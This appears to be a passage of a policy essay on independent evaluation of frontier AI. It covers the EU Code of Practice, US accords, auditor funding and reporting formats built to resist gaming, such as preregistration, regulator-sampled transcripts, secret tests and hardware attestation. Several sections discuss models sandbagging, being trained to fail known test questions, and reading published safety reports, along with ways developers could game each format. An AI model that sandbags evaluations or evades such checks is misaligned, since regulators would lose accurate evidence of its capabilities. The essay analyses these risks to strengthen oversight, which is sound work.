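Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if one has a better scaffold. A regulator could still rerun an evaluator's exact setup to check that the evaluator was honest, and then try a stronger setup to look for capabilities the evaluator had missed.

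Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and for biological weapons there may be only a handful. A central fund that pays fixed fees would be easier to set up and would remove the evaluator's financial reason to please the developer.

### What governments can check

The EU has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice, a company that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, as well as testing it itself. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable,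 but the company itself decides whether they apply.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information meets the Code's standard of best practice and might be enough for a minor update. For a large jump in capability, they suggest grey-box access and substantial information, which they consider the state of the art. They would save white-box access for the biggest advances or cases where the release decision depends on the results.

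Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts appointed by the Commission don't owe their jobs to the developer, so they avoid the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. But the AI Office will learn little from its own tests unless its staff are as good at elicitation as the developer's.

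In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is about as long as the Code's 20 business days, so it could allow a serious evaluation. In September, a coalition urged the White House, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to release the voluntary framework behind these reviews. While the framework is confidential, the public can't judge what passing a review means.

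Government institutes choose their own tests and don't need developers' fees. Britain's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

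The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will work like accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Such an audit can establish whether a company did what its safety framework promised, but it may not establish whether the promised tests were any good. The audited company also pays for the audit, as the factories did in Gujarat.

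### Who would check the evaluators

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

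The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

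Several proposals from 2026 would fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators, which is closer to the Gujarat reform. In Congress, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes provisions on independent verification and on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

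The industry has so far preferred a looser arrangement. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, for use "where appropriate". Accountants have also begun to offer a product that, according to Desai, combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

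The proposals differ most on how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but they would ban payment by the audited company only from AAL-3 upwards. At the two levels they thought feasible by mid-2026, a developer could still pay its own auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that this is too lenient, although Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-2 auditors to disclose their terms and avoid depending on a single client. A standards body would also have to decide what counts as a competent test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to design.

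## Which reporting formats are hard to game

A reassuring report can mislead a regulator in four ways. The developer may have left out worrying results or put too little effort into elicitation, the model may have sandbagged, or the system in use may differ from the one the developer tested. No reporting format prevents all four. A format is hard to game if a developer can't use it to report a misleadingly low result without telling a lie that somebody could catch.

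### Free-form summaries

In a free-form summary, the developer decides what to describe and in how much detail. California's transparency reports largely take this form. A summary costs a company almost nothing beyond the testing itself, and a specific false statement can lead to penalties. But a vague summary can be true and still hide all four problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as easy to arrange but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own.

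### Checklists and third-party statements

The STREAM standard is a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test represents, what scores would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question
- **Test construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits
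- **Model performance:** average or maximum scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline performance:** how humans did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and any serious disagreement among staff

A report earns a point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, though some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, so a developer can't leave out human experts' scores just because readers could find them in the original paper.

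McCaslin and colleagues tried to make their questions specific enough to prevent empty answers. For example, they ask what experience the test's question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the company developed the test. They also give an invented example of a useful threshold, in which novices score 60% on an easy laboratory test. If a model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, so the developer has to test further.

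A checklist can expose weak elicitation, but not setups that the developer never mentions. On some criteria, a developer can also get full marks by explaining why it never tried other test conditions or never compared its automated grader with human graders. A regulator should therefore read the answers as well as add up the points.

When an independent body vouches for details too sensitive to publish, it should state what it examined and whether it found the work adequate. Regulators can infer little from a statement that only confirms the body received a file. The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which could help decide who may sign such statements. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators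 of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Registering tests in advance

With advance registration, the developer gives the regulator a dated plan before testing. The plan lists the tests, the setups, the reasons for excluding a run and the scores that would change the developer's conclusion. Afterwards the developer accounts for every run, including abandoned ones. This makes it much harder to drop a bad result or change a threshold.

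The plan has to cover details that look minor, such as how to score refusals. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 40 scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the developer excludes them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers fix such rules beforehand and disclose how many prompts they tried during development, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the final plan. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, even though doing so isn't necessarily misconduct.

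*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies registration even earlier, with a checklist item on whether the evaluation's designers publicly registered their plans before building it. These are still proposals, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require registration.

A regulator could stop a developer from running the tests privately first by requiring registration before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried this for a different problem: researchers who use AI models as research tools can pick whichever configuration gives the answer they want. The study first ran 11 configurations of two tasks on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the data, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with rules for which future models would count. It then tested six models released after that date,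 so nobody could have chosen the configurations to suit those six.

A developer can test early versions of its own model months before anyone else, so it would have to register its test plan before training produces anything worth testing. But as the comparison with drug trials showed, a plan that specifies every detail can stop honest testers from repairing a broken scaffold. A regulator could instead let developers change the setup, as long as they report the highest score from any valid run. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting maximum scores, because one dangerous answer can do serious harm.

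In the earlier example with five independent setups, almost no capable model gets a negative report under this rule, but there are more false alarms. Each setup wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, so at least one of the five flags 23% of them. After a positive report, the probability that the model has the capability is then 65%, compared with 89% for a single setup. A developer with a harmless model would have good reason to investigate the alarm and show the regulator what went wrong.

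Registration takes planning time. *Reproducibility* recommends it overall but cites evidence that it can stress researchers and lengthen projects. Registration also does not improve a weak test.

### Transcripts chosen by the regulator

A transcript is the full record of what a model received and produced during a test. A reader can see whether the model refused, lost access to a tool, ran out of tokens or said it was being tested, so transcripts are better evidence about elicitation than a developer's description.

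The EU's Code of Practice already calls for some reporting formats that are hard to game. Under Measure 7.3, a company must give the European Commission's AI Office all results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare scores across model versions and settings. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also provide any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

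A regulator who checks only five sampled runs can easily miss a problem. If a faulty tool spoiled 20% of the runs, the chance that all five look fine is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of runs, the regulator needs to sample 59.

The Code also leaves the drawing to the developer. A developer that doesn't like its first five samples can draw again, and in this example it would get a clean set after about three attempts on average. Each set would be random, so the regulator would see nothing wrong. It would be safer for the regulator to do the drawing:

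1. The developer numbers every transcript and calculates a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It sends the regulator the complete list of hashes.
3. The regulator picks numbers at random.
4. The developer hands over those transcripts, and the regulator checks them against the hashes.

The developer could still leave a run out of the log, so someone should compare the log with the developer's computing records. A small random sample will also usually miss a rare success. If a model succeeded once in 500 runs, a random sample of five runs would include that success only 1% of the time, so the regulator should also ask for the highest-scoring runs.

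Reading the transcripts takes the most work, since a long agent run can fill thousands of pages and an expert may have to judge whether what the model did was dangerous. The transcripts may also arrive late. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit its full report up to 15 business days after putting the model on the market. Meanwhile, it has to provide an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding but doesn't have to include the test results.

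### Scores at several levels of effort

A developer can report a model's score at several levels of elicitation effort instead of just one, so the regulator can see whether it was still rising when the testing stopped. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example:

| Setup | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| Better scaffold | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| Better scaffold, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 81.9% |

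A developer that reported only the top row would make the model look much weaker. But the last row combines higher limits with a change in how the developer picks answers, so a reader can't tell which change helped. Changing one thing at a time is more informative.

Testing at the lower levels takes only modest extra compute. If each level uses twice the budget of the one before, five levels together use 31 units, while the top level alone uses 16. A developer may even be able to work out the whole curve from the top-level runs by recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. The result could be slightly inaccurate if the model adjusts its token use to its budget.

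A developer can game the curve by using a scaffold that breaks down on long tasks, which makes the score level off early. Randomly chosen transcripts from the highest level would help a regulator notice this. A sandbagging model could also produce a flat curve.

### Secret tests and surprise retests

A regulator can write its own questions, keep them secret and compare the results with the developer's. If a model scores 20% on the developer's 200 questions and 45% on 200 equally difficult secret ones, the gap is extremely unlikely to be luck. The developer may have trained the model to do badly on the known questions, or may have made a mistake in testing.

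*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends secrecy for this reason. It proposes secure hardware that would hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator, so each would learn only the final result. Researchers have built a prototype using existing secure-computing technology. Without such hardware, the questions usually have to pass through the developer's own computers. The Code forbids companies to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, but an evaluator would struggle to verify compliance.

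Surprise retests address a different problem, that the model may change after the report. A regulator could open an ordinary account and repeat part of the evaluation on the released model. If a developer reports ten evaluations and three are misleading, a regulator that retests two at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one misleading result. If the next report also has three misleading results out of ten and the regulator again retests two, the chance of picking at least one across both reports rises to 78%.

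A model used through an ordinary account has safeguards, so a regulator must ask the developer for a version without them to measure the underlying ability. The developer then knows a test is coming, even if it doesn't know the questions. A model that does badly on the whole subject would also do badly on secret questions, so secrecy protects only against training on particular questions.

In Europe, the AI Office can already run its own tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. But it must first consult the AI Act's Board, which makes a quick surprise test harder to arrange. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for access and independent experts, entered into force on August 10.

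Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A serious programme of secret tests would need more such advisers and a steady supply of new questions.

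### Claims that lapse

A developer can state exactly what it claims, what the claim assumes, and when people should stop relying on it. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires much of this. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

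Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators can keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it. If no outsider tested the model, the company must justify that too.

Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Delaney and colleagues observe that safety arguments based on a model's lack of ability are the most likely to weaken over time, which is a good reason to give every such claim an expiry date. They also cite METR's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of explaining missing evidence, because METR said it had skipped certain sabotage tests that the model's limited abilities made unnecessary.

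If a named executive has to sign the claim, the company can't easily blame a misleading statement on a junior employee. But a developer can still choose conditions that will never apply or that only it can observe. A condition such as "if the model's capabilities change materially" lets the developer decide whether it has been met. An outsider can check conditions tied to a fixed date, a new tool for customers, a higher token limit or a published technique that raises the score above a stated level.

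These claims are easy to write but create legal risk, so a company's lawyers may try to make them vague. Without the outside review that Barnett and Thiergart propose, a developer could also list its assumptions, admit that it can't defend half of them, and release the model anyway.

### Proof that the same model is in use

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The environment can produce a signed record of exactly what ran inside it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure for a government agency that uses AI to review grant applications:

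1. The processor calculates hashes of the model, the software that runs it, and the instructions.
2. It signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
3. An independent verifier compares the hashes with a public, dated list of approved ones.

If anybody swaps the model or changes the instructions, the hashes no longer match.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) adapts this to safety tests. The secure hardware ties the test result to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions. When somebody later uses the model, the hardware can produce a record that links the answer to the audited model and its test result. The user could give that record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The developer can also test a compressed copy of the model and prove that it came from the full one. A regulator would then want to know how much ability the compression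 removed.

The technology isn't ready for large commercial services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that a proof of this kind was one to four years away. Researchers knew how to do it in principle, but it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that AI companies would need a system for managing the signing keys, and none exists yet. The proof also fails if the developer controls the whole chain of hardware and keys. Until the technology is ready, an inspector could visit the data centre and compare the hash of the model in service with that of the tested copy.

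Even a perfect proof that customers are using the tested model doesn't show that the test was demanding. Customers may also connect the model to better tools than the testers used.

### The formats compared

| Format | Omitted results | Weak elicitation | Sandbagging | Mismatch with use | Easiest way to game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form summary | No help | No help | No help | No help | Write vaguely | Almost none |
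| Checklist | Some help | Some help | No help | Some help | Describe one setup and omit the others | Writing time |
| Advance registration, with every run counted | Strong help | No help | No help | No help | Run the tests privately first | Planning and delay |
| Transcripts chosen by the regulator | Some help | Strong help | A few clues | No help | Keep runs out of the log | Expert readers |
| Scores at several levels of effort | No help | Strong help | No help | Some help | Use a scaffold that fails on long tasks | Computing time |
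| Secret tests and surprise retests | Some help | Depends on the regulator's skill | Some help | Strong help | Make the model fail the whole subject | Skilled staff and new questions |
| Signed claim that lapses | Some help | No help | No help | Strong help | Choose conditions nobody can check | Legal risk |
| Technical proof of identity | No help | No help | No help | Strong help, for the model itself | Control the signing hardware | New hardware and engineering |

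These reporting formats offer the least protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Whatever format the developer uses, it also has to report evidence of whether the model was trying, such as its score after extra training.

### Rewriting a reassuring claim

Here is an invented claim of a familiar kind:

> We worked with leading experts to evaluate Model M extensively for biological risks. The model can discuss biology in depth, but it does not meaningfully help people seeking to develop biological weapons.

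Hardly anything in this paragraph could turn out to be false. The developer doesn't define "meaningful", describe the people it has in mind or say what would have changed its conclusion. The next version, also invented, combines the strongest features that are feasible today:

| Line in the new claim | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|
| "With Model M, people with at most a science degree are less than 10 percentage points likelier to write a workable protocol for growing a harmless stand-in virus than with internet search alone." | What "meaningful" means. The claim doesn't cover trained biologists or hands-on laboratory work. |
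| "We registered this threshold on January 12, before training began. The annex contains all four registered tests and 31 other runs." | The developer didn't choose the threshold to fit the result. The regulator can compare the number of runs with computing records. |
| "Of 200 people with internet search, 12 succeeded. Of 200 who also had the model, 14 did. The difference is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −4 to 6." | The whole interval is below the 10-point threshold, so the study was large enough to support the claim. |
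| "Participants used a version that doesn't refuse, with the tools listed in the annex." | Refusals don't explain the low success rate. |
| "On 250 laboratory questions, the model scored 31%, 38%, 42% and 43% as we raised the token limit tenfold each time. Science graduates averaged 55%." | More computing time had almost stopped helping, at least with this scaffold, and the model was still below the graduates. |
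| "Extra training on similar questions raised the score to 47%. The same amount of training raised the score on harmless biology questions by 4 points too." | The model shows no sign of holding back on the dangerous subject in particular. |
| "The regulator chose 60 transcripts from our log and found no refusals or tool failures." | Such faults probably affect fewer than about 5% of the logged runs. |
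| "An evaluator chosen by the regulator gave the model 250 secret questions. It scored 45%." | The developer's result doesn't depend on questions it knew in advance. |
| "An inspector confirmed on June 3 that the model in service matches the tested copy." | On that date, the results applied to the model that customers were using. |
| "The best evidence against our claim is that the three most complete protocols all came from people using the model." | The developer looked for contrary evidence, and the regulator knows where to investigate. |
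| "This claim lapses on December 1, or earlier if customers can train the model, gain new tools or exceed the tested token limit, or if a published method raises its score above 55%. Signed by the chief safety officer." | When to stop relying on the claim, and who is responsible for it. |

The new claim is much narrower than the original. A developer that wants to reassure the regulator about laboratory work would need another study, and if it can't afford one, it would have to say that it doesn't know. The study with 400 participants would be expensive, but many of the other lines mainly require the developer to keep good records and let somebody check them.

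The regulator still has to decide whether a written protocol for a harmless virus is a good proxy for a real attack, and whether 10 percentage points is an acceptable increase. Experts can usefully debate both questions, which they couldn't do with the original paragraph.

### Objections to detailed reporting

A developer shouldn't publish everything it gives the regulator, because some details would help attackers. It can usually publish a redacted sample question. Delaney and colleagues would put details of protections against dishonest employees in a confidential annex. They also say developers should consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the published report.

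Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, asks whether reports should indicate what has been redacted and whether it affects the conclusions. They should, because readers could then tell whether a developer had removed dangerous instructions or test results. A regulator that collects transcripts and unprotected models also becomes a target for thieves, so it may be safer to inspect the most dangerous material at the developer's offices.

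The second objection is that companies will treat a checklist as a formality. This is likely if the regulator only counts completed items. Randomly selected transcripts and retests make that approach riskier, because a developer that writes "extensive elicitation" may have to show runs in which the model stopped after two minutes. It is probably better to shorten the checklist than to leave the answers unchecked.

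Published questions can leak into training data, which usually raises a model's score and may cause a false alarm about a dangerous capability. A developer could also train a model to fail the questions, which is worse because the low score would reassure the regulator. Regulators can publish the method and a few examples, keep the real questions secret, and replace them regularly. New questions need to be as difficult as the old ones so that regulators can compare results from different years.

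Finally, a fixed format can become outdated, which is why McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM. The Code partly avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, but companies can argue about what that means. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI, so a regulator could revise the required tests and elicitation methods much more often. It could keep the rules about registering plans, counting runs, preserving transcripts and identifying models, because those rules don't depend on how a particular model works.
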